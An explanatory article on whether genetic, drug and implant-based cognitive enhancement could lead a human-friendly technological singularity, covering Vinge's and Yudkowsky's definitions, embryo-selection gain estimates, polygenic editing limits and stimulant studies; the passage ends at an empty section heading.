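# Could human cognitive enhancement bring about a human-friendly singularity, and what would it do to human desires?

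## What a singularity through human enhancement would be

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence makes change so fast or so deep that present understanding no longer applies. Most writing on the subject assumes that this intelligence will be a machine, but some writers think it could be human. They expect genetics, drugs, brain implants or close work with computers to make people much more intelligent within a few decades, and those people to drive and steer the change. They hope that a singularity led by people would go better for people than one led by machines. Cognitive enhancement is the general name for any method that raises a person's ability to think, learn or solve problems above what it would otherwise have been. Older texts often call it intelligence amplification.

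### Three meanings of "singularity"

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he prepared for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He traced the term to the mathematician John von Neumann, who had spoken in the 1950s of technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

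Later writers used "singularity" for several different ideas. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2007, distinguished three of them and gave each a modest "core" claim and a more ambitious "strong" one.

Accelerating change is the idea that advances in technology speed up further advances, so people who judge the future by the past will underestimate how much will change. The strong form of the idea holds that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can date the arrival of new technologies fairly precisely. The idea, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, does not require anyone to become more intelligent.

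An intelligence explosion is a loop in which more intelligent minds create still more intelligent minds. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in a passage that Vinge quotes. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

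Good's definition covers only machines. Applying the argument to people requires assuming that enhanced people would be better at designing enhancements. Yudkowsky assumes this in his example, in which people whose brains were linked to computers would probably use their added intelligence to design the next generation of links. In his strong claim, he compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement sets off only half an improvement, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., or 2, and the process dies out. If each sets off nine-tenths of one, the total is 10. The total can keep growing until it reaches physical limits only if the average is one or more. Enhancement could therefore lead to further enhancement for a while and still stop well short of an explosion.

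The remaining meaning of "singularity" is a limit to prediction, which Yudkowsky calls the "event horizon" and credits to Vinge. On this view, minds smarter than ours would make a future that we cannot foresee. In the strong version, we cannot foresee any of it.

Yudkowsky's main point is that the core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. For example, extending the historical trend in computer chips to 2099 assumes that superhuman minds would neither speed up the trend nor make the future unpredictable. The idea of a human-friendly singularity has a similar tension. Calling the outcome friendly is a forecast, so it is compatible with the intelligence explosion but not with the strong version of the limit to prediction.

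### Vinge's four routes

Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might come about:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a superhumanly intelligent entity
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that one could reasonably regard the users as superhumanly intelligent
- biological science that improves on the natural human intellect.

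Interfaces and biological enhancement would bring about a singularity by enhancing human beings. Networks would do so only in part, since their users would be components of something larger.

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave explicit years because a colleague had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising results within thirty years. His prediction rests largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he noted that every route except biology depends on that improvement. The prediction is therefore weak evidence about when genetics or drugs might produce much more intelligent people.

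Vinge also argued in the essay that the human side of the subject deserved more attention. He used "intelligence amplification" for networks and interfaces, and listed biology separately. One of his reasons was that amplification was already under way, mostly without its developers recognising it, since every improvement in people's access to information is in some sense an increase over natural intelligence. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Another was that building on a working human mind should be easier than finding out what a mind is and then constructing a machine that has all of it. He suggested several projects, including chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers, software that would make groups of people more effective than their members, and direct links between nerves and electronics.

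Vinge had hoped these paths would also be safer than AI, but he ended up unsure. One of his reviewers said that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge himself thought that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one descended from animals that fought to survive.

Later writers gave biology a larger role. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* lists biological enhancement and brain-computer interfaces as alternatives to programming an intelligent machine. In *biointelligence explosion*, David Pearce expects genetic selection and editing to drive a biological version of the loop.

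### What IQ measures

Vinge's example of the PhD and the workstation shows why it matters how intelligence is measured. Together they would score higher than the person alone, but the person's unaided score would stay the same. Raising either score counts as cognitive enhancement. IQ points, the usual unit for gains from genetics and drugs, measure unaided performance.

An IQ score compares a person with other people. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15 points. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in six scores above 115, one in 44 above 130, one in 740 above 145, and one in 2,300 above 150. Strong enhancement means a gain of roughly 30 to 50 points or more, compared with the few points that people claim for present methods. It would take an average person to between 130 and 150, or higher, on today's scale.

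That is a very large change for the individual, but it does not by itself produce anything superhuman, since more than 180 million people alive now would score above 130. Minds beyond the present human range would appear only if people who were already exceptional made the same gain, and the scale stops being useful there. On the same bell curve, a score of 200 corresponds to about one person in 76 billion, so no test maker could find enough people to calibrate a test at that level.

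What cognitive tests measure within the ordinary range is fairly well established. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reviews more than a century of research. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on all the others, however different the skills appear to be. The psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 studies and found in each a general component that accounted for around 40% of the differences in performance. Researchers call this component *g* and do not know what causes it. Scores are stable, with results at age 11 correlating at 0.6 to 0.7 with results at about 80. Scores at the end of primary school correlate with national examination results at 16, in some studies as highly as 0.8, and they correlate moderately with performance at work. People who score 15 points higher in youth have a 20–25% lower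 risk of death and of a range of illnesses over the following decades.

These associations are among people who differ naturally, so they do not establish that someone whose score rose by 15 points through a drug or an implant would get the same benefits. Average scores also rose across generations in the middle of the twentieth century, from a cause that Deary and colleagues describe as still mysterious. A rise in scores therefore needs some independent check, such as better work on real problems, before anyone treats it as a rise in ability.

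Deary and colleagues stress that the tests do not measure many of the cognitive and non-cognitive differences between people. A friendly singularity would depend on what people want and how they treat others, and a high score shows only how well a person solves certain problems.

### What "partly genetic" means

Researchers express the genetic share of differences in IQ as heritability: the proportion of the variation in a trait, within a particular group of people, that goes with genetic variation among them. In its narrow form it is the ratio

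h² = V_A / V_P

where V_P is the total variance of the trait and V_A is the part that comes from genetic effects which simply add together. As *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* explains, the measure comes from agriculture, where it helps breeders to estimate how far a trait such as milk yield will respond to selection.

Heritability is measured for a group at a given time, and it can change if the group's circumstances change. A trait that depends heavily on genes can still have low heritability. *Genes, Heritability, ‘Race’, and Intelligence* gives the example of the number of fingers on a hand. Genes build the hand, but much of the variation in the number of fingers comes from accidents with tools and machines. High heritability also sets no limit on what a new drug, school or device could do, because it describes only the differences that exist under present conditions.

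Estimates of the heritability of intelligence vary with age and method. Twin studies infer genetic influence from how much more alike identical twins are than fraternal twins. Across twin and family studies of all ages, Deary and colleagues put the figure at about 50%, with estimates as low as 20–30% in some samples of children and around 70% in adults. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (Van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026) cites 60–80% from studies of twins and siblings. The common genetic variants recorded in large DNA studies account for much less, about 19%. Rarer variants, which these studies capture poorly, probably explain much of the gap.

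Two cautions apply to the lower figure. Much of the DNA evidence comes from UK Biobank, a large British health study whose main reasoning test has only 13 or 14 questions, and van den Berg and colleagues report that when people take it twice, their scores correlate at only about 0.6. Some of the genetic signal may also come from the homes that parents provide rather than the child's own genes. For the test given at the first visit, van den Berg and colleagues compared relatives to isolate the effect of the child's own genes and obtained 21%, against 23% in the population at large. That is reassuring, but the standard error was 9 percentage points, so the true figure could be a good deal lower.

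Heritability has limited practical meaning for enhancement. It implies that there are, in principle, genetic differences in intelligence to select or edit, but it does not identify the variants responsible or show how much anyone could gain by choosing among them.

### What would make it human-friendly

"Human-friendly" has no settled definition. Vinge came close to one when he asked what people would want if they could shape the singularity to their most extravagant hopes. He answered that humans would become their own successors, that knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice, and that people who remained unaltered would be treated kindly.

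A usable definition has to be more exact about who benefits, and it can consist of three tests. First, unenhanced people, whether they cannot have the enhancement or do not want it, must stay safe. Second, they must keep their standing and a share in what the new world produces. Third, people who do change must be able to endorse what they become.

A singularity could pass one of these tests and fail another. Vinge suggested that benign treatment might include giving unaltered people "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". People in that position might be safe, but they would have lost their standing, since their authority would be only a pretence kept up by others. Vinge also saw a difficulty with the third test. He argued that a mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, and that once it has become great enough, it is unclear what fellow-feeling it could have with the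 person it started as. An enhanced population could treat everyone else well and still gradually come to care about things that its earlier members would have rejected.

### Four conditions

Before any of those tests matters, enhancement has to bring about a singularity in the first place. That requires four things.

Enhancement would bring about a singularity only if the gains were large enough to create a new kind of mind. A few extra IQ points would help many people in their work, but would not do that. Vinge doubted that faster thinking alone would be enough either, since a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight.

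For enhanced people to start or steer the change, enhancement must produce superhuman intelligence before Vinge's other routes, which rely on computers. Methods that act on embryos involve a delay because the person has to grow up. A child born in 2026 will be four years old in 2030, the last year of Vinge's range.

They must also reach enough people, though the size of the gains and the number of people who receive them can partly make up for each other. Raising a thousand people from an IQ of 100 to 130 would make little difference, because many millions already score that high, but a thousand people much more intelligent than any living scientist might change a whole field. Such a small group would, however, put everyone else's standing at risk.

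Lastly, enhanced people would have to produce better enhancements, and each round would have to yield at least as much as the one before. If the gains shrink with each round, society becomes more capable, possibly with much faster science, but the process levels off without an intelligence explosion.

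## Embryo selection and germline editing: how large the gains could be

Germline methods act on eggs, sperm or embryos, so they affect a future person and that person's descendants. Embryo selection is the only one sold as a way to raise intelligence. A couple with several embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) use a genetic prediction to choose which one to implant, and can expect this to add a few points to their child's IQ. Other methods could in theory add 30 points or more, which would count as strong enhancement, but each depends on at least one step that no laboratory had completed with human cells by 2025.

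### How a polygenic score works

Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, and nearly all the common ones have tiny effects. A polygenic score adds these effects into one prediction:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ... + βₘxₘ

Here x₁ is the number of copies of the first variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), β₁ is the estimated effect of one copy, and m is the number of variants in the score. Researchers estimate the effects from the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. They mostly run ordinary regressions and then shrink the estimates so that they predict better together, as a sceptic of the industry explains in The Infinitesimal's *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*.

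Researchers usually express a polygenic score's accuracy as the share of variance it explains, which is the square of its correlation with the trait. According to King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict*, scores explain up to 18% of the variance in cognitive and educational outcomes.

Most such figures come from unrelated people, so they can partly reflect the homes that parents provide. Parents choosing an embryo are comparing siblings, who usually share a home and inherit a random mix of their parents' variants. A score that predicts differences between siblings is therefore much more likely to reflect the child's own genes.

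Polygenic scores can be much less accurate between siblings than among unrelated people. Emily Merchant, a historian of science at UC Davis, notes that the latest score for years of education explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. Scores built for cognitive ability seem to lose less accuracy. Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, tested its score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank and found that its effect between siblings was 88% of its effect among unrelated people. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* reports a larger drop in a different group, so the ratio is still in dispute.

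### The gain from choosing one embryo

The review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* explains that laboratories can now affordably read variants from across an embryo's genome. In 2021, Genomic Prediction, the first company to sell polygenic selection, announced the first baby chosen this way, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*.

The expected gain from implanting the highest-scoring of n embryos is

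gain = Eₙ × s × r

Eₙ is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. The term s is the standard deviation of IQ among full siblings. Siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, so about half of the variance lies within families, and s is 15 × √0.5 = 10.6, or about 11 points. The term r is the correlation between the score and IQ among siblings. For a score that explains 19% of the variance in IQ between siblings, r is √0.19, or 0.44.

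With five embryos, the gain is 1.16 × 10.6 × 0.44, or about 5 points. With ten, it is 1.54 × 10.6 × 0.44, or about 7. Doubling the number of embryos from five to ten therefore adds less than 2 points.

These gains are relative to an average embryo, which is the expected result of choosing without the test. Companies can also advertise the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos. Because a bell curve is symmetrical, the lowest score is expected to be as far below average as the highest is above it, so the gap is twice the gain. For ten embryos the gap is about 14 points, but only a couple who would otherwise have implanted the lowest-scoring embryo would gain that much.

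The gain is also an average over many couples. With a score that explains 19% of the variance, the child's IQ would still vary by about 10 points around the prediction. On the same assumptions, the chosen embryo's eventual IQ would fall below the couple's average about one time in four. The highest-scoring of ten embryos would have the highest eventual IQ only about one time in four.

Couples can lose much of the benefit through how they choose among their embryos. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, found that excluding only the embryos at highest risk of a disease achieves little compared with choosing the one at lowest risk. Likewise, a couple who discard the embryo with the lowest IQ score out of ten and pick at random from the rest gain less than 1 IQ point. Choosing the top-scoring of ten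 embryos gains 7 points, but only about 5 if the score gives equal weight to IQ and an unrelated trait, such as disease risk. Some embryos also fail to implant, so couples have to use lower-scoring ones.

### What companies claim, and how regulators responded

In 2019, Karavani and colleagues estimated in *Cell* that screening would gain about 2.5 IQ points with five viable embryos, roughly what a typical IVF cycle yields, and about 3 points with ten. Under the formula, those gains imply that their score explained about 4% of the variance between siblings.

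Nucleus Genomics, an American company founded in 2021, made a larger claim in September 2026 when it launched a set of prediction models called Vitruvian. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, said the intelligence model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". According to the news site Freedom Bunker, the company's whitepaper gives 14.3 points as the expected gap between the top and bottom embryos in a batch of ten. For five embryos the gap is 10.8 points. Nucleus states in the whitepaper that choosing the top embryo over an average one is worth half the gap, or about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) also warns that parents cannot expect a 14.3-point gain for their child.

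The more modest figures match the formula, since Nucleus reports that its score explains 19% of the variance between siblings. They are still more than double the 2019 estimates. The share of variance explained rose almost fivefold between the two estimates, but the gain rose much less because it depends on the square root of that share.

Room for further improvement of this kind is limited. Nucleus says its score already captures about 62% of the genetic variance due to common variants. A score that captured all of it would raise the gain from ten embryos to about 9 points. Gwern's *Embryo selection*, based on the technology of 2016 and 2017, reached the same ceiling from estimates of how much variance common variants explain. Adding rare variants could raise this ceiling.

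Herasight reports similar results, with a correlation of about 0.45 between its score and general ability among siblings, which would give a little over 7 points from ten embryos. The two companies' figures are not independent evidence, though, because both tested their scores mainly on siblings in UK Biobank, who took the same short reasoning test. Both also corrected for that test's low reliability. The correction is reasonable in principle, since parents care about a child's ability and not one test result, but it assumes that the test's errors are random and that it otherwise measures general ability. Without the correction, Herasight's correlation in UK Biobank is 0.36, which would give just under 6 points. Herasight also tested its score on American children aged 9 and 10, who had taken a longer set of tests, and found a corrected correlation of 0.41. It has not fully published how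 it built the score, so outsiders cannot reproduce these results.

Nobody has yet measured the gain directly. All these estimates come from siblings conceived without selection, and the first child selected by polygenic score is still of primary school age.

In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's review body, concluded that Nucleus's marketing had overstated how accurately the company predicts disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour (The Biotech Times, *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims*, 2026). It recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it could tell which embryo would be the smartest, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The objection is compatible with an average gain of 7 points, because selecting embryos by score can raise the average even if the score usually fails to identify the smartest one.

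Two committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) went further in December 2025, concluding that polygenic screening for disease was unproven and that clinics should not offer it outside supervised research. They cited weak evidence for its accuracy, safety and clinical value. In the full opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), ASRM opposes using the test for nonmedical traits and declines to discuss them. The opinion therefore provides little information about how large an IQ gain could be, although many of its criticisms of polygenic scores for disease also apply to those for IQ.

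### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Selecting from far more embryos would not achieve strong enhancement either. The best of a thousand is only 3.2 standard deviations above the average, about twice as far as the best of ten. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, proposed repeating the selection over several generations in the laboratory:

1. Test a batch of embryos and select those with the highest scores.
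2. Take stem cells from them and turn the cells into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes add up, then implant an embryo from the last round.

No child is born between rounds of selection, so a generation might take months instead of decades. Shulman and Bostrom calculated the gains assuming that predicted IQ varies among embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which is what a perfect polygenic score would give if narrow-sense heritability were 50%. The table shows their figures alongside versions scaled down for a score that explains 19% of the variance between siblings.

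| Selection | Gain with a perfect score (IQ points) | Gain with a 19% score (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 | 11.6 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 | 15.0 |
| Best of 10, five rounds | under 65 | under 40 |
| Best of 10, ten rounds | under 130 | under 80 |

The figures for repeated rounds are upper limits because each round uses up some of the variation that the next one needs. If all the embryos descend from one couple, the variation runs out quickly and the later rounds amount to close inbreeding, which can bring out harmful recessive variants. Starting from many unrelated people would reduce both problems, but the child would be only distantly related to most of them.

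The score also becomes less accurate as the rounds go on. Many variants in a score don't affect IQ themselves and predict it only because people tend to inherit them along with a nearby variant that does. Forming eggs and sperm reshuffles the chromosomes, so each round breaks some of these links. Cattle breeders correct for this by measuring new animals and re-estimating the effects. A laboratory running through ten generations of embryos would have no adults to measure, so it could not tell whether the later rounds were still raising intelligence.

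Repeated selection also requires making working eggs and sperm from stem cells, a process called in vitro gametogenesis. This works in mice. In 2023 a Japanese team led by Katsuhiko Hayashi even made eggs from the cells of male mice, although only seven pups were born from 630 embryos. Work with human cells is less advanced. In 2024 a team led by Mitinori Saitou grew large numbers of precursors of eggs and sperm, but these had not completed meiosis, the division that halves the number of chromosomes. In 2025 researchers at Oregon Health & Science University instead placed the nuclei of skin cells in donated human eggs. They made 82 eggs that could be fertilised, but only about 9% developed for around six days, and the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

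Laboratory-made eggs would help even without repeated rounds of selection, because a couple could choose from a hundred embryos instead of five. With a 19% score, the expected gain would rise from about 5 points to about 12. The philosopher Marcelo de Araujo expects selection to reach the market before editing, so in *The Ethics of Genetic Cognitive Enhancement* he concentrates on the ethics of combining selection with laboratory-made eggs and sperm.

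### Selecting cells and chromosomes

Iterated meiotic selection would avoid making embryos between rounds of selection. A laboratory would put cultured cells through meiosis, test the resulting cells, each with a single set of chromosomes, and join the best of them into cells with two sets. It would then repeat the process. This would be faster than making embryos each round, and the laboratory would not create or discard any until the end. But getting human cells to complete meiosis correctly in a dish is an unsolved problem. Testing is also difficult because reading a cell's DNA normally destroys the cell, so the laboratory would have to grow copies of each single-set cell first or join cells before testing them.

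Chromosome selection would take the best chromosomes from several cells and assemble them into one cell, which could produce a large gain in a single step. Each parent has 23 pairs of chromosomes and normally passes on a random, reshuffled mixture of each pair. The laboratory would instead choose the better chromosome from every pair, making 46 choices across both parents.

A score that explains 19% of the variance between siblings would give predictions that vary among unrelated people with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. If all 46 of a person's chromosomes contribute equally and independently, each contribution has a standard deviation of 6.5/√46, or a little under 1 point. The better of two chromosomes is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so each choice adds about 0.54 points and all 46 add about 25. A perfect score like the one Shulman and Bostrom assumed would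 add about 40.

Selecting each chromosome separately gains much more than the 7 points from choosing among ten embryos, because each embryo's genome combines good chromosomes with poor ones. With the scores now available, even the best combination from two parents would fall short of strong enhancement. Larger gains would require better scores or chromosomes from more than two people. Biologists have moved single chromosomes between cultured cells since the 1970s, but assembling a complete chosen set without damaging it is far beyond current technique.

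### Editing many variants

Selection can only use variants that the parents or donors already have, whereas editing could put a chosen variant into any embryo. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, modelled the effect of changing several variants at once and calculated that a relatively small number of edits could greatly reduce a person's risk of diseases such as coronary artery disease, Alzheimer's disease and diabetes. They called the technique speculative but thought it might become feasible within three decades. Their *Author Correction* (2025) acknowledged two earlier simulations of germline editing for disease that the paper had left out.

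Their results do not carry over easily to intelligence, because some disease variants have large effects and the common variants linked to intelligence do not. Suppose 10,000 common variants, all with equal effects and each with two equally frequent versions, explain 30% of the variance in IQ. Switching one copy of one variant to the version linked to higher IQ would then add about 0.12 points, and gaining 30 points would take about 260 edits. Real effects are unequal, so editing the variants with the largest effects first would require fewer edits.

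Researchers can already make many genetic edits in animals. In 2023, a team reported on kidneys from pigs with 69 edits, but 59 of those disabled copies of the same viral sequence, which is much easier than changing hundreds of different places in the genome. The pigs were also cloned from edited cells, so the researchers could check the cells in a dish and keep the good ones.

The record of editing human embryos is short and poor. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. The edits did not reproduce the natural variant he was trying to copy, and he later went to prison. Other researchers found in 2020 that cutting an embryo's DNA could cause it to lose part or all of a chromosome. Newer editors change single DNA letters without cutting both strands, which makes such damage less likely. But even a small risk of error per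 edit adds up over many edits. If each of 260 edits had a 99% chance of causing no unwanted change, the chance that none of them would cause one would be about 7%.

### The epigenetic bottleneck

The obvious way to avoid these errors is to work in cultured stem cells, as with the pigs. Scientists could edit millions of cells, read their DNA and discard the failures. Repeated selection and chromosome selection would also use cultured cells. With all these methods, the final cell must still produce a healthy child, which requires more than correct DNA.

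Chemical marks on DNA and on the proteins that package it help determine which genes are active. These marks make up the cell's epigenetic state, which differs greatly between a skin cell, a stem cell and an egg, and eggs and sperm also differ from each other. For roughly a hundred human genes, an embryo uses mainly the mother's copy or mainly the father's, depending on marks laid down while the egg or sperm was forming. Mistakes in these marks can cause serious developmental disorders, and cells kept in culture tend to lose some marks or acquire abnormal ones.

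The body prepares an egg or sperm by erasing most of the marks in its precursor and laying down new ones appropriate to the parent's sex. In women, this process begins before birth and finishes only when the egg matures. Laboratories have to reproduce these stages or find a way around them. Cloning takes a shortcut, in which an egg has to reset an adult cell within hours, and it can fail often. Dolly the sheep was the only live lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs.

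For these reasons, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who advocates strong germline methods, regards the epigenetic state as their main bottleneck. Almost all of these methods need a correct epigenetic state, and solving that problem once would make many of them usable. The epigenetic state is also difficult to check. A laboratory can compare a cell's DNA with the intended sequence, but there is no complete standard for a healthy egg's epigenetic marks, and measuring them usually destroys the cell. Researchers can learn a lot from animals and from embryos in a dish, but some faults might appear only in children, or in adults decades later.

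### Whether the predictions would hold at very high IQ

Even if every laboratory step worked, the promised gains would depend on how far polygenic scores remain valid outside the conditions in which researchers tested them.

Editing demands the most from the scores because it requires knowing which variants cause higher intelligence. A couple choosing among embryos can rely on a marker that has no effect itself, because siblings inherit long stretches of DNA and the marker usually comes with the variant that matters. Editing only the marker would do nothing. Researchers can often narrow the cause down to a group of neighbouring variants but can't tell which is responsible. If only one edit in three hit a real cause, the 30-point gain in the earlier example would take about 780 edits, 520 of which would add risk without benefit.

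Variants also affect more than one trait. Visscher and colleagues note that a variant can raise the risk of one disease while lowering the risk of another, and evolution may have kept some variants rare or common for unknown reasons. The evidence on intelligence is fairly reassuring within the ordinary range. Herasight looked at 20 psychological traits in American children and found that those with higher scores had fewer symptoms of ADHD and fewer psychotic-like experiences. It found no increase in autistic traits, though some earlier genetic studies had given reason to fear one. But the children were only 9 or 10, too young for many psychiatric conditions to have appeared, and the study compared children from different families. The results also provide no evidence about a person with hundreds more favourable variants than anyone has ever had.

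Most of the data comes from people of European ancestry, and the scores work less well for others. In the same group of children, Herasight's score kept about 89% of its effect among Hispanic Americans, 66% among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans, although the last figure comes from only 136 children. If the same losses applied between siblings, a gain of 7 points from ten embryos would fall to between 4 and 5 for African American and East Asian couples. Merchant reports that the education score keeps almost none of its effect among people of colour.

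The largest predictions also assume that effects keep adding up however many favourable variants a person has. In the example with 10,000 variants, an average person carries half of the favourable copies, and adding the other half would raise IQ by more than 1,100 points. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hsu argued similarly that an ideal genome might correspond to an IQ of over 1,000. Such a score would be meaningless on any test, and nobody has ever had a genome close to the ideal one. Shulman and Bostrom put the limit below 300 points because they expected diminishing returns.

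Animal breeding gives the assumption some support. Between 1957 and 2005, selection made meat chickens grow about four times as large by the same age, so additive effects can carry a trait far beyond its original range. But those chickens also developed leg and heart problems, and breeders could see the results in every generation and correct for them.

There are signs that the effects of genetic variants on intelligence vary even within the normal range. *The differential effects of common and rare genetic variants on cognitive performance* found that the influence of common variants grows as children get older, and grows more among those who already perform well. High scorers might therefore gain more than a simple sum predicts, but this also makes a population's average effect an unreliable guide to the extremes. A gain of 5 or 7 points would keep almost every child within the range already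 studied. A gain of 30 points would do the same for most children of average parents, although their combinations of variants would be unusual. Few people in any of these studies have an IQ above about 150, so predictions beyond that point rest almost entirely on the assumption that the variants' effects still add up.

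## Drugs, gene editing and implants for adult brains

Enhancing adults would avoid the roughly twenty-year wait for a selected or edited embryo to grow up, and researchers could see results within weeks or months. However, today's methods for adults have small effects, and no one has yet made the potentially stronger ones work in people.

### Stimulant drugs

Healthy people who want to think better mostly take three prescription drugs. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil for narcolepsy. All three increase the activity of dopamine and noradrenaline, chemical messengers involved in motivation and alertness. *Beyond attention* cites a global survey in which 14% of people had taken drugs of this kind in the past year to improve their performance, up from 5% in 2015. Such figures are rough, since estimates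 for the United States alone range from 2.1% to 58.7%.

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies that compared a single dose with a placebo in people who were not short of sleep. They measured each effect as a standardised mean difference:

SMD = (mean with drug − mean with placebo) / standard deviation

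By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one.

| Drug | Studies | Overall effect (95% confidence interval) | Functions that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.32) | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), inhibitory control (0.27) |
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.21) | Updating of working memory (0.28) |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | 0.21 (−0.06 to 0.47) | None |

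On the IQ scale, 0.21 standard deviations would be about 3 points and 0.12 about 2. The comparison is loose because the studies tested particular mental functions and the effect of a dose wears off. The true effects may also be smaller, because Roberts and colleagues could not obtain usable data from 22 papers, many of which had reported no effect. They concluded that dextroamphetamine does not improve cognition, but the confidence interval for its effect is too wide to settle the question.

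Laboratory tests of memory and attention are also much simpler than most intellectual work. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used a harder task, the knapsack problem. Participants see a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and look for the most valuable combination that stays within a weight limit. Each added item doubles the number of possible combinations, so doing well requires a systematic approach. Forty people aged 18 to 35 took each of the three drugs and a placebo in four separate sessions, at least a week apart.

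Participants found the best combination about half the time, and the drugs made no clear difference to how often they succeeded. But on the drugs they worked harder and ended up with slightly less valuable knapsacks. With methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they had spent on the hardest ones with the placebo. On the drugs, they also moved more items in and out of the knapsack, but each move added less value. With modafinil, though, the increases in time and moves were too small to distinguish from chance. Participants' first full knapsack on the drugs had less in common with the best one, which suggests they chose items more randomly. People whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on each of the drugs, while weaker performers improved.

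Brain scans suggest why stimulants might increase effort without improving ability. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) compared scans of 5,795 children, 337 of whom had taken a stimulant that morning. Those 337 showed differences in brain regions linked to wakefulness and reward, similar to the differences seen with longer sleep, but not in attention networks. A trial of methylphenidate in five healthy adults showed the same main changes. On this account, the drugs make people more awake and the task more rewarding, so people persist for longer without becoming better at it. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which low performers gained the most from stimulants, while high performers gained nothing or did worse but believed that they had improved.

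In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025) asked 75 students to study four short texts and sit an exam on them the next day. Students who took methylphenidate before studying averaged 6.6 out of 10, those who took it before the exam averaged 7.0, and those who took only placebos averaged 6.4. These differences could easily arise by chance. But with about 25 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a large effect, of around 0.8 standard deviations, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit.

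Larger doses are unlikely to turn these small gains into large ones. Performance tends to rise and then fall as the drugs' effects on the brain increase, and someone who is already alert and motivated may be near the peak. This is a particular problem for a singularity led by enhanced people, because it would depend on making the best thinkers better.

### Training and stimulation

Cognitive training improves performance on the tasks that people practise and on similar ones, but probably not general ability. Giovanni Sala and colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses in 2019 and found that the benefit to dissimilar tasks fell to about zero once they allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results. Schooling has a better record. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018, from data on more than 600,000 people, that an extra year of education raises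 IQ by 1 to 5 points. It is unclear how much of that gain is in general ability, and many people already spend well over a decade in education.

Other methods stimulate the brain through the skull, with magnetic pulses or weak electric currents. A 2015 review by Jared Horvath and colleagues found no reliable cognitive benefit from single sessions of direct current, but when Shrey Grover and colleagues pooled 102 studies in 2023, they found modest improvements from alternating current. Both kinds of current spread through large areas of tissue, so they cannot adjust individual circuits. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen guesses that magnetic stimulation might remove things that hold people back but would not let them understand more than they already can at their best.

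### Editing the genes of adult neurons

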